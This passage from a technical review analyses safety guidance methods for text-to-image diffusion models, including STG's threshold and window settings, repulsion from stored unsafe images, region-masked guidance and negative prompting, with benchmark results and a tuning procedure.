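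The threshold saves less compute when images are generated in batches. Unless the software separates the images, it computes a gradient for the whole batch whenever at least one image exceeds the threshold. If each image independently has a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold at a given step, a batch of four has a 76% chance of needing a correction. Grouping images by how risky their prompts look would help.

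### Which steps the update ratio selects

The update ratio, γ, is meant to be the share of steps at which STG may apply a correction. These steps form one continuous window in the middle of generation, but the STG paper defines that window in two different ways. In the text, a ratio of 0.8 with T = 50 steps means steps 5 to 45, about 80% of them. The paper's algorithm sets the limits at (1−γ)T and γT, which gives steps 10 to 40, about 60%.

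The difference grows as the ratio falls:

| Update ratio | Window in the text | Window in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 to 45 | 10 to 40 |
| 0.6 | 10 to 40 | 20 to 30 |
| 0.4 | 15 to 35 | None |

The text gives only the first window, and the other two extend the same rule. Below 0.5, the algorithm's lower limit is higher than its upper limit, so no step qualifies.

The main example in the instructions for Na and colleagues' code supports the text's rule for the ratio over the algorithm's. It uses steps 5 to 45 with a strength of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.01, and the paper pairs that strength and threshold with a ratio of 0.8. A second example adds STG to DUO, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained to avoid unsafe content, and uses steps 20 to 30. That range gives a ratio of 0.2 under the text's rule and 0.6 under the algorithm's, but the paper reports 0.8 for its experiments with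 DUO. The code takes the first and last step instead of a ratio, so a developer can avoid this ambiguity by recording those steps.

The instructions also describe the threshold differently from the paper, which applies τ to the total harm score. The corresponding option in the code is a minimum confidence used inside the scoring function, which suggests that it applies to each NudeNet box separately. The difference hardly matters at a threshold of 0.01. At 0.20, an image with three boxes scoring 0.10 each would exceed a threshold on the total (0.30), but none of the boxes would pass on its own.

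### Spacing the updates out

The code can also apply updates at regular intervals, such as every fifth step. Spaced updates could suit a small compute budget because the sampler reuses the last corrected embedding until the next check. In the DATE experiments, Na and colleagues found that corrections at neighbouring steps generally pointed in similar directions, unlike those further apart. A correction at step 20 may therefore have much of the same effect as one at step 21.

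A few updates did achieve a good part of the gain in those experiments. With CLIP similarity as the score, the results on everyday captions were:

| Updates in 50 steps | Time for 64 images | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.64 min | 0.3204 |
| 5 | 7.82 min | 0.3237 |
| 50 | 24.20 min | 0.3292 |

Five updates gave 38% of the full improvement for 12% of the extra time. When the score was ImageReward, a model of human preferences, five updates gave 25% of the full improvement in that score, also for 12% of the extra time.

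Na and colleagues also compared evenly spaced updates with the same number of updates grouped early, in the middle or late in generation. All four schedules did better than no updates, and the middle and late groups were best at matching the image to the text. This gives some support to STG's middle window, but only for image-text matching. For safety, they report only that a higher ratio raised the defence success rate and lowered prior preservation, and they do not compare spaced with consecutive updates.

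The result may differ for safety, because a short window misses harm that becomes visible only after it closes. Checking every fourth step from 5 to 45 covers the whole period with 11 scores, but each correction then has to last for four steps. With a normalised gradient, a schedule with a quarter as many corrections may need a higher strength to have the same effect. A developer should compare the two schedules with the same number of scored steps and tune the strength separately for each.

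### Lowering the threshold on violence prompts

Na and colleagues tested three thresholds on five models, using their CLIP-based violence score and Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts. They used GPT-4o to evaluate the finished images. Each cell in the table below gives the defence success rate, then prior preservation.

| Model | Steps | Unguided | τ = 0.20 | τ = 0.18 | τ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
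| FLUX | 28 | 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 28 | 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.57 |
| SDXL | 50 | 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| LCM | 4 | 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.48 |
| PixArt-α | 20 | 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.56 | – |

A change of 0.04 in the threshold had a large effect on every model tested across the full range. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.16 raised the defence success rate by 0.42 on FLUX, 0.26 on Stable Diffusion 3, 0.52 on SDXL and 0.57 on LCM, but reduced prior preservation by 0.25, 0.19, 0.08 and 0.18 respectively. Even at 0.16, GPT-4o rated 20% to 32% of the images unsafe.

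SDXL seems to have the best trade-off, but one of its prior preservation figures is odd. Between thresholds of 0.18 and 0.16, its defence success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.77 while prior preservation stayed at 0.80. More corrections should change the images more, as they did on the other models. The 0.80 at the 0.16 threshold may be correct, but a developer should repeat the test before relying on it.

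LCM uses four steps, so the sampler can correct an image at most four times, and each step determines a large part of the picture. Guidance still worked, with the highest defence success rate at a threshold of 0.16, but it also changed the images most. At a threshold of 0.20, prior preservation had already fallen to 0.66, while more than three-quarters of the images were still unsafe.

Everyday captions show the unwanted damage from steering better than violent prompts do, because their images need no correction. Na and colleagues used a CLIP score to measure how well images matched such captions. The unguided models score between 30 and 34, and the table shows how much each threshold lowered the score.

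| Model | τ = 0.20 | τ = 0.18 | τ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| SDXL | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| LCM | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| PixArt-α | 0.10 | 1.21 | – |

On the first four models, the loss stays small as the threshold drops to 0.18, then rises sharply at 0.16. This is probably because some ordinary images score above 0.16, so the sampler begins to correct pictures with nothing violent in them. On PixArt-α, this already happens at 0.18. The same scoring model and text therefore need different thresholds on different generators.

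With Stable Diffusion v1.4, Na and colleagues fixed the threshold for violence at 0.05 and varied the strength from 0.1 to 3. Since 0.16 already affects everyday images on the newer models, 0.05 probably triggers a correction at almost every step in the window, whatever the image shows. At that level the threshold saves little or no time, and the strength alone controls the trade-off. The setting is reasonable for a test made up of violent prompts, but a public service that copied it would use extra compute correcting nearly all its harmless images.

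### Running time and memory

Na and colleagues also measured how much compute STG uses for a batch of four images. The comparison includes SLD and SAFREE, which steer with text descriptions of unwanted content instead of an image score. The prompts appear to be Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The "varied setting" is a number the paper labels τ.

| Method | Strength | Varied setting | Time | Memory | Defence success rate | Prior preservation |
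|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 15.8 s | 8.2 GB | 0.08 | – |
| SLD | – | – | 22.7 s | 13.5 GB | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| SAFREE | – | – | 23.2 s | 13.6 GB | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| STG | 2.0 | 0.15 | 23.9 s | 45.4 GB | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| STG | 2.0 | 0.40 | 30.4 s | 45.4 GB | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| STG | 0.5 | 0.80 | 50.8 s | 45.4 GB | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| STG, half precision | 2.0 | 0.15 | 14.0 s | 22.8 GB | 0.79 | 0.89 |
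| STG, half precision | 2.0 | 0.40 | 20.7 s | 22.8 GB | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| STG, half precision | 0.5 | 0.80 | 35.0 s | 22.8 GB | 0.91 | 0.84 |

**The table's label τ (threshold) is probably a mistake for γ (update ratio).** A higher threshold should mean fewer corrections, less time and less safety, as the paper itself says. But in the table, raising the setting from 0.15 to 0.40 at the same strength increases both the time and the defence success rate, as a higher update ratio would. The value 0.80 is also the ratio in the paper's other nudity experiments. If the numbers are ratios, the highest threshold in those experiments was 0.20, not 0.80. The ratios of 0.15 and 0.40 would also have to follow the text's rule for the window, because the algorithm's rule would leave no steps to correct. Neither the code's instructions nor Na and colleagues' conference slides cover the table, so neither confirms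 the correction.

If the setting is the update ratio, the table gives an estimate of the time per correction. This assumes that denoising still takes 15.8 seconds, that the ratio is the share of the 50 steps that fall inside the window, and that the sampler corrects the batch at every step in the window.

| Ratio | Steps in the window | Extra time | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 8.1 s | 1.08 s |
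| 0.40 | 20 | 14.6 s | 0.73 s |
| 0.80 | 40 | 35.0 s | 0.88 s |

This is 0.7 to 1.1 seconds per correction for four images, or about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per image. The third assumption is the weakest. If the score was below the threshold at some steps, the sampler made fewer corrections and each one took longer. At DATE's 1.35 seconds per correction, the extra time would be enough for about 6, 11 and 26 corrections. These counts are also plausible, although DATE used a different scoring model and the calculation ignores the time spent scoring the other steps.

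The widest window seems to add too little protection to justify the extra time. In full precision, it took 20 seconds longer than the middle setting and raised the defence success rate from 0.88 to 0.92. Ring-A-Bell has 95 nudity prompts, so with one image per prompt the difference is about four images. In half precision, the widest window took 14 seconds longer and the rate was 0.01 lower. But the strength also fell from 2.0 to 0.5 between these two settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the window. Weak corrections may also take longer, because the score stays above the threshold for more steps.

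The benefit of extra computation varies in other methods too. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) varied the compute budget of a different safety method on four sets of prompts, including Ring-A-Bell and I2P. Larger budgets generally lowered the attack success rate but took longer, and the size of this trade-off differed between the sets. A time limit chosen on one set of prompts may be too low or needlessly high for another.

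**Peak memory does not depend on the number of corrections.** STG used the same amount in all three full-precision settings because the peak comes from a single correction. A smaller batch or half precision lets the system fit on a smaller graphics card, while narrowing the window only saves time. Guidance added 37.2 GB for four images, or about 9 GB per image if the increase is proportional to batch size.

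A developer can also use much less memory on harmless images. The software normally starts storing the denoiser's intermediate results for the gradient before it has computed the score. It can instead score the image without storing them, then repeat the calculation and store them only if the score reaches the threshold. Each correction then takes slightly longer, and the system still needs enough memory for harmful images.

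Half precision, which stores numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, also cut STG's running time by 31% to 41%. At the narrowest setting, STG in half precision was faster than unguided generation in full precision. This comparison favors STG, because the unguided model, SLD and SAFREE would probably also run faster in half precision, and the table does not include those times. In the DATE experiments, Na and colleagues got worse results when they also converted CLIP, their scoring model, so they kept it in full precision. The saving was still large because the diffusion model does most of the computation.

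At similar running times, STG had a slightly higher defence success rate than SLD and much better prior preservation, but it used more than three times as much memory. The comparison may change when a service must cover several harms. *When Safety Collides* (2026) describes an addition to SLD and SAFREE that handles conflicts between harm categories. On a faster graphics card than Na and colleagues used, SAFREE took 3.9 seconds per image alone and 3.98 with the addition. With SLD, the addition added about one second per image for each category, and seven categories took 10.2 seconds, 2.58 times as long as SLD alone. STG can score one decoded image with several detectors and add up the results, so each further harm requires another detector run but no extra run of the denoiser.

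### A tuning procedure

The three settings affect one another, so changing them all at once makes the results hard to interpret. Na and colleagues suggest choosing an update ratio, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, according to the time available, setting the threshold according to the scale of the score, and using the strength to balance safety against prior preservation. The procedure below sets the threshold first because the threshold determines how often harmless images receive corrections.

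**1. The developer calibrates the threshold on harmless and harmful prompts.** They generate images from each kind of prompt without guidance and record the harm score at every step from 5 to 45. Scores of finished images are not enough, because the sampler compares the threshold with scores of partly formed ones.

The highest score in each run is the most useful number, since a single high score can trigger a correction. Repeated checks can turn a low false-alarm rate per check into a high rate per image. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 40 checks would lead to unnecessary corrections in 33% of harmless images. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the real figure should be lower, but measuring it requires the highest score from each run.

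The developer then chooses an acceptable share of harmless runs to correct, such as 5%, and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of those runs exceed. If many harmful runs stay below the threshold, the harm score does not separate the two groups well enough, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

Leaving harmless images alone has a measurable but possibly small benefit. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes a safeguard that checks whether a prompt is unsafe and modifies only the prompts it flags. Removing the check and modifying every prompt lowered the average CLIP score on harmless prompts from 28.41 to 28.29. The choice of threshold also has to account for harmful prompts, because a threshold chosen only to protect harmless images could be so high that guidance almost never starts.

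**2. The window should fit the time budget.** Switching to half precision should come before any cut to the window. In Na and colleagues' table, a ratio of 0.40 in half precision took 20.7 seconds and had a defence success rate of 0.92. A ratio of 0.15 in full precision took 23.9 seconds and reached only 0.79, though it preserved more of the original image.

The next task is to time an ordinary sampling step, a scored step and a correction on the system that will run the service. Suppose the limit is 25 seconds for a batch of four, unguided generation takes 15.8 seconds and a correction takes 1.35. That leaves 9.2 seconds, enough for six corrections. If the limit applies to every batch, the sampler can score only six steps, since each could trigger a correction. These steps can be in a short window or spaced out. If the limit applies to the average, the window can be much wider, because most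 batches will need few corrections or none. Another option is to score more steps but stop after a fixed number of corrections, which limits the time but leaves later harm uncorrected.

**3. The developer raises the strength until the images are safe enough.** With the threshold and window fixed, the developer starts with a weak correction and increases it in large steps. For violence on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Na and colleagues used 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, which is a reasonable series to try. For nudity they used 0.5, 1.3 and 1.8 with a threshold of 0.01. These numbers suit their scoring models, and another score may need a different range.

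At each strength, the developer generates images from the harmful prompts and records the defence success rate, prior preservation and running time. The developer also reruns the harmless prompts, because the threshold limits how many of them receive a correction at first, but a stronger correction does more damage to each image it changes. If the images start to drift from their prompts, the developer can use an option in the code that penalises distance from the original embedding. Both of the code's STG examples set that penalty to zero.

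The best guidance strength is the lowest one that reaches the safety target. If none does, the recorded harm scores help show which setting to change. If unsafe images score below the threshold throughout, the threshold is too high or the score doesn't measure that kind of harm. If the score is still above the threshold at the end of the guidance window, there were too few guided steps, and a wider window may help. If the score falls but the image remains harmful, the guidance has made the detector's score inaccurate, and raising the strength would probably make that worse.

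## Limiting guidance to the steps and image regions that need it

A diffusion model fixes an image's layout and subject in the early steps and its detail in the late ones. An early correction can turn an unclothed figure into a clothed one and leave enough steps for the rest of the scene to adapt, but a late correction can change only small shapes and textures, with few steps left to repair any damage. The timing of guidance therefore affects image quality as well as the amount of computation.

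This favours early guidance, but harm scores are least reliable in the early steps. In *SafeCtrl*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small module to locate objects in unfinished images and measured its accuracy throughout generation. Accuracy was low in the noisy early steps, rose sharply later and was stable in about the last fifth of the process (below step 200, counting down from 1,000). One response is to find a signal that works on blurred images. Another is to wait until the image is clearer and then correct only the part that looks harmful.

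### Repelling samples from stored unsafe images

A developer can collect images that the model should not produce and push new samples away from them. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents one version of this method, called the Safe Denoiser. Yusuf and colleagues built on this image method to develop the Safety-Aware Denoiser for text.

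The clean estimate approximates an average over the possible finished images. If p is the probability that the finished image will be unsafe, that average splits into a safe part and an unsafe part:

E_data = (1 − p) · E_safe + p · E_unsafe

Solving for the safe part gives the Safe Denoiser:

E_safe = E_data + β* · (E_data − E_unsafe), where β* = p / (1 − p)

The weight β* is the odds that the image will be unsafe, so the correction is strong when harm is likely and almost zero when it is unlikely. In the earlier one-number example, where the finished image is 0 with probability 0.8 and a harmful 2 with probability 0.2, the average is 0.4 and β* is 0.25. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.25 × (0.4 − 2) = 0, the value of the safe image.

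A real sampler has to estimate both E_unsafe and β*. Kim and colleagues replace E_unsafe with a weighted average of the stored images, giving the most weight to those nearest the current sample. As with the text version, the exact weight β* is impractical to compute, so they use the sample's average closeness to the stored images, multiplied by an adjustable strength. In a two-dimensional test, halving the exact β* left some samples in the unsafe region, while doubling it cleared that region but also emptied the safe area around it.

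For text-to-image models, they apply the correction only at noise levels from 1.0 down to 0.78, about the first 11 of 50 sampling steps. Later corrections hurt image quality because they push the image away from an average of many photographs, which is a blur. This adds unwanted structure when the image needs only fine detail.

The nudity tests used 515 stored images. On MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts that mostly avoid explicit words, unguided Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced nudity 96.2% of the time. The Safe Denoiser alone lowered this to 63.3%, the text-based method SAFREE to 60.1%, and the two together to 46.9%. The correction added 0.02 seconds to the 3.18 seconds an image normally takes, because it needs no scoring network and no gradient through the denoiser. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit, since Kim and colleagues chose the stored images with NudeNet at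 a cut-off of 0.6 and judged the output with the same detector and cut-off.

Correcting only the samples whose estimated weight exceeded a threshold worked better than correcting every sample. This held even for safety, as the attack success rate was lowest at an intermediate threshold.

Repulsion without a threshold can damage images outside the class it targets. In a test without one, Kim and colleagues used photographs of Chihuahuas to stop an ImageNet model from generating that breed. The share of "Chihuahua" images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero, but the share of correct images across the other 999 classes also fell, from 76% to 14%.

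Results were weaker for mixed harms. With 3,000 stored images covering seven categories, adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average probability of inappropriate content, as measured by Q16, from 0.153 to 0.144. The probabilities for illegal activity and shocking content rose slightly.

Stored images are most useful when words cannot identify the problem. The prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings" names no artist, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated a close imitation of Munch's *The Scream* from it. With four versions of the painting as the stored images, the model still depicted Barbie but no longer in Munch's style.

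### Shielded Diffusion

*Shielded Diffusion* (2024) describes a simpler form of repulsion. Each stored image y has a "shield" of radius r around it. If the clean estimate x̂0 falls inside the shield, the sampler adds

(r − ‖x̂0 − y‖) · (x̂0 − y) / ‖x̂0 − y‖

The correction moves the estimate directly away from the stored image y to the edge of the shield. If the estimate is already outside the shield, the correction is zero. With a radius of 2 and y at 0, an estimate at 0.5 moves to 2, and an estimate at 3 stays at 3.

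Overlapping shields can cancel each other. If the stored images are at −1 and 1, an estimate at 0 receives two equal pushes in opposite directions and does not move. The method also measures distance between latents, which may not reflect how similar the images are in meaning. In the Chihuahua test, it did even more damage than the Safe Denoiser, leaving only 1% of images in the other classes correct.

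Shielded Diffusion's corrections tend to be strongest early and to stop before generation ends, even without a fixed window. This suggests there might be a general reason to guide early.

### Safety-Guided Flow and the critical window

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, combine the two repulsion methods in one framework and use it to argue for an early window. They measure closeness with a Gaussian kernel:

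k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel is 1 when two images are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. From this kernel they compute the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two distributions. For one sample x and N stored images y_i, its square is

E(x) = 1 + C − (2/N) · Σ k(x, y_i)

where C depends only on the stored images. Increasing E moves the sample away from them, so the sampler adds a multiple λ of the gradient to the clean estimate:

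∇E(x) = (2/σ²) · Z · (x − Σ w_i y_i)

Z is the average kernel value, and the weights w_i add up to 1 and are largest for the nearest stored images. The kernel's push has the same direction as the Safe Denoiser's when both use the same bandwidth. It matches Shielded Diffusion less closely, because the two pushes have the same size only at one chosen distance. With one stored image at 0 and σ = 1, the kernel's push is 0.20 at a distance of 0.1, 1.21 at 1 and 0.07 at 3. It is therefore weak when the sample almost coincides with the stored image, where a shield's push is strongest.

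In the experiments, the software resets the bandwidth according to the sample's distance from its nearest stored images. This prevents the push from vanishing, but it also pushes harmless images that are far from all the stored ones.

**The argument for an early window** comes from control theory. Let b(x) be a function that is positive for safe samples and negative for unsafe ones, and let s run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image). Kim, Kim and Park assume that, near the boundary between safe and unsafe, guidance always raises b at a rate of at least μ per unit of strength. They also assume that the model's own movement changes b at a rate of at most L·|b|. Their theorem states that the sample is safe by a margin δ at a deadline s_c if

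e^A(0) · b(x at s = 0) + μ · ∫ e^A(u) · λ(u) du ≥ δ

The integral runs from 0 to s_c, and A(u) is the integral of L from u to s_c. Guidance at time u is weighted by e^A(u), which is larger at earlier times. If L is 3 and the deadline s_c is 0.4, the weight is 3.3 at the start and 1.3 at s = 0.3. Intuitively, an unsafe sample can drift further into the unsafe region at a growing rate, so it is easier to steer back early. Guidance can stop after the deadline, provided that the unguided model keeps safe samples safe.

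The proof has a gap because its second assumption limits how fast the model moves a sample, but not the direction. The model could pull a sample that has just become safe back towards the boundary. The effect of an early push would then fade, and later guidance would matter more. The theorem also assumes that guidance points towards safety at every step, including the early ones where the clean estimate is poor. Kim, Kim and Park acknowledge that limiting the model's movement is a strong assumption, and that real guidance may not align with the ideal direction.

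Kim, Kim and Park's toy test used points in eight clusters arranged in a ring, with one cluster marked unsafe. They compared the generated points with the safe clusters using the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 1.009 with guidance throughout generation and 0.937 with guidance only in the first half, an improvement of about 7%. The test was much simpler than image generation.

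The nudity tests used the same 515 stored images as the Safe Denoiser. The table shows attack success rates and FID on everyday captions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 |
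| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 |

Safety-Guided Flow had the lowest rate with both text-based methods. But its guidance window, from 1.0 to 0.6, was longer than the Safe Denoiser's, so the kernel may not explain all of the difference.

Kim, Kim and Park then varied the window's length, first with the strength fixed and then with the total amount of guidance fixed, and also moved a window of fixed length to later steps. In all three comparisons, windows that began at 1.0 and ended at 0.8 or 0.6 had the lowest attack success rates. In some images, nudity reappeared when guidance continued for longer. However, the fixed-strength comparison used a strength of 0.03, 20 times the 0.0015 used for the results in the table, so long windows may do less harm at the lower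 strength.

The memorisation test gives less support to early stopping as a safety measure. Kim, Kim and Park fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as the stored set. The similarity figure below is the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images, so lower means less copying.

| Guidance runs from 1.0 to | Similarity | FID |
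|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.437 | 41.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.338 | 32.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.328 | 35.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 36.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.324 | 40.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.317 | 43.07 |

The shortest window gave the best image quality, but the longest prevented slightly more copying. (The main results pair the shortest window's FID with a similarity of 0.328, but the detailed results list that similarity for the next window.) Stopping guidance early also gave better quality in a test of image variety on Stable Diffusion 3. Guidance throughout raised FID from 29.77 to 36.81, while stopping at 0.78 raised it only to 31.81 and kept most of the gain in variety.

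### Reconciling the early and middle windows

STG applies guidance from roughly step 5 to step 45 of 50. It skips the first few steps, where Safety-Guided Flow is supposed to work best, and continues long after Safety-Guided Flow stops at about step 20.

One possible explanation is that distance to stored images depends on broad patterns already present in a blurred estimate, whereas NudeNet needs recognisable body parts. Late repulsion may also cause more damage than STG because it adds blurred structure directly to the image, while STG changes the prompt embedding and lets the denoiser redraw the image.

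Which steps need guidance also seems to depend on the content. Kim and colleagues guided between steps 800 and 200 to remove Chihuahuas, but at every step to reduce the share of female faces a face generator produced. A dog's breed may depend on details that appear later than the general outline of a nude figure.

Evidence from other methods on when to apply guidance is mixed. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses a detector's gradient, as STG does, but multiplies it by t/(1−t), where t = 1 is pure noise. The factor is 9 at t = 0.9 and 0.11 at t = 0.1, so even this detector-based method guides most strongly near the start. For text, *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports that the Safety-Aware Denoiser also limits its corrections to an early window. However, Yusuf and colleagues found that longer guidance reduced memorisation further. Kim, Kim and Park also warn that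 their theorem may not cover text models that make larger changes late in generation.

Na and colleagues did not compare early and middle windows for safety, and Kim, Kim and Park varied the window only for repulsion from stored images. A direct test would use the same harm score and target in both windows. Until someone runs one, a developer with a suitable image collection could use repulsion for about the first ten steps and a detector after that. Repulsion adds so little computation that the combination would take hardly longer than the detector alone.

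Another solution is to detect harm later but apply the correction from the beginning. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* describes a sampler that checks each clean estimate until one's CLIP score exceeds a threshold. It then adjusts the prompt embedding to lower the score and generates the image again from the original starting noise. The correction can therefore change the layout, even though the sampler detected the harm several steps in. In the standard setting, the sampler checks only the first ten steps, so it can miss harm that appears later. It repeats the process up to three or five times, and each restart adds to the running time.

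### ASCG: a gate and a map of the harm

Nudity usually occupies only part of an image. In four examples from *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), heatmaps of nudity were strongest on the chest and lower body and weak on faces and backgrounds. Applying guidance equally strongly across the whole image would risk changing the background for no benefit.

*ASCG* (Adaptive Spatial Classifier Guidance; Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) limits guidance to particular steps and image regions. Its classifier was trained directly on noisy latents, so it needs neither the clean estimate nor the decoder. The training set had 6,000 images in four equal classes: general objects, clothed people, nude people, and clothed people with colour damage. The last class imitates the neon blotches and distorted colours that excessive guidance can cause, so that the classifier does not label ruined images as safe.

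At each denoising step, ASCG does the following:

1. The classifier examines the noisy latent, and a technique called Grad-CAM maps where it finds evidence of nudity. Grad-CAM measures how strongly each of the classifier's internal feature channels affects the "nude" score, adds up the channels with those weights and keeps only the positive values.
2. The sampler averages the map and compares the result with the training images. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution's cumulative curve.
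3. If that value is 0.1 or less, the sampler takes an ordinary step. This is the gate.
4. If the value is above 0.1, the sampler converts each location on the map to the same kind of scale and marks the locations that reach a second threshold. This is the mask.
5. The software computes a gradient that raises the probability of the safe class and lowers that of the nude class:

   g = ∇ log p(safe | x_t) − λ_rep · ∇ log p(nude | x_t)

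6. The sampler multiplies g by a large number inside the mask and a smaller one outside it, then uses the result to correct the noise prediction, as in ordinary classifier guidance.

A gate value of 0.1 corresponds to a score 1.28 standard deviations below the training average, so the sampler skips guidance only when there is very little sign of nudity. Unlike a hard mask, ASCG's mask still applies weak guidance outside the marked area, which gives some protection if the map misses part of the harmful content.

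Kil and colleagues tested the gate and mask separately on three sets of nudity prompts. Their success rate is the share of images that a multimodal model classified as safe or only partly exposed.

| Version | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.866 | 0.646 | 0.531 |
| Gate only | 0.845 | 0.671 | 0.525 |
| Mask only | 0.852 | 0.747 | 0.555 |
| Gate and mask | 0.887 | 0.835 | 0.590 |

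The gate alone helped slightly on Ring-A-Bell and hurt slightly on the other two sets. The mask alone helped on two of the three sets. Using both gave the best results on all three, with by far the largest gain on Ring-A-Bell. That set usually has 79 prompts, so the gate's gain there is about two images and the combined gain is about 15.

Much of the improvement comes from images that are partly exposed instead of fully nude. On Ring-A-Bell, the share of fully nude images fell from 0.304 to 0.089, while the share of completely safe ones rose only from 0.316 to 0.392. The completely safe share fell slightly on the other two sets, from 0.415 to 0.408 on UnlearnDiff and from 0.175 to 0.162 on MMA-Diffusion. On those two sets, a service that does not allow partial nudity would have gained little from the gate and mask.

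The comparison also doesn't test the gate on harmless prompts, where it should help most by avoiding unnecessary changes. All three sets consist of prompts meant to produce nudity.

### SafeCtrl and other region-based designs

SafeCtrl, from Zhang and colleagues, also finds a harmful region and corrects it, but it uses small trained modules instead of a gradient during sampling. The modules run alongside Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose weights stay fixed. One module compares the denoiser's internal image features with a few learned "unsafe" vectors and produces a risk map M, with values near 1 where it finds harm. The other produces a safer version of the cross-attention output, the signal through which the prompt influences each location. The software then blends the two:

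new output = (1 − M) · original output + M · safer output

Where M is 0, the prompt has its normal effect. Where M is 0.8, 80% of the signal comes from the safer version.

The first module learns from images with hand-marked regions, and ten per concept were enough in the localisation tests. The second needs no marked regions. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe images through direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to produce the safe image in each pair. Zhang and colleagues apply the corrections mainly in the later steps, where the risk map is accurate. This schedule is almost the opposite of Safety-Guided Flow's, and their method relies on the map to protect the rest of the image.

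To measure the value of the map, they also applied the safer output to the whole image. On I2P prompts, the results were:

| Version | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 586 | – | 31.65 |
| Whole image | 48 | 20.69 | 30.53 |
| Risk map | 55 | 12.14 | 31.54 |

SafeCtrl's mask allowed seven more detections but kept the images much closer to normal quality and to their prompts. ASCG's mask, by contrast, improved safety on two of the three prompt sets. This may be because ASCG's mask strengthens guidance inside the harmful region, while SafeCtrl's removes guidance everywhere else.

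Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) use a different gate in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They compare the direction in which the prompt moves the noise prediction with the direction in which a harmful concept would move it. Once the cosine between the two exceeds a threshold, guidance stays on for the remaining steps. ASCG checks the score at each step, so its guidance can switch off as soon as the score falls, even if the prompt later brings the harm back. Keeping guidance on avoids this, but one false alarm then affects the rest of the run.

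Masks need to be calibrated separately for each kind of harm. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses location thresholds of 0.6 for nudity, 0.5 for blood and 0.3 for weapons. It also enlarges the masked area when the user supplies an image to edit, because the harmful region is harder to locate. Harm that depends on the whole scene, such as a threatening arrangement of ordinary people, may have no region to mask.

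## Negative prompting and its adaptive versions

Negative prompting steers a diffusion model away from its own prediction for a description of the unwanted content, so it needs no harm score. Writing "no nudity" in the ordinary prompt does not have the same effect. For example, in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2025) note that Stable Diffusion almost always produces a man with a mustache when prompted for a gentleman from the 1800s without one. They attribute this to the text encoder's poor handling of negation.

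### The two common formulas

One version subtracts a harmful direction from the prediction for the user's prompt:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, c) − λ · [ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t)]

Here c_neg is the embedding of the negative prompt, such as "nudity", and λ is a fixed strength. The difference in brackets is the change in the noise prediction when the denoiser receives the negative prompt instead of the empty prompt. Each step needs three denoiser predictions, one each for the user's prompt, the negative prompt and the empty prompt.

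The other version puts the negative prompt in the place of the empty one in classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = (1+w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t, c_neg)

This needs only two predictions, as many as ordinary generation, so it adds no running time. Rearranging it shows how the two versions are related:

ε̂ = [(1+w) · ε(x_t, c) − w · ε(x_t)] − w · [ε(x_t, c_neg) − ε(x_t)]

The first bracket is ordinary classifier-free guidance, and the rest is the subtraction used in the first version, with λ equal to w. Replacing the empty prompt therefore means a developer cannot change the strength of the push without changing the guidance scale. At the common scale of 7.5, the harmful direction always has a weight of 6.5.

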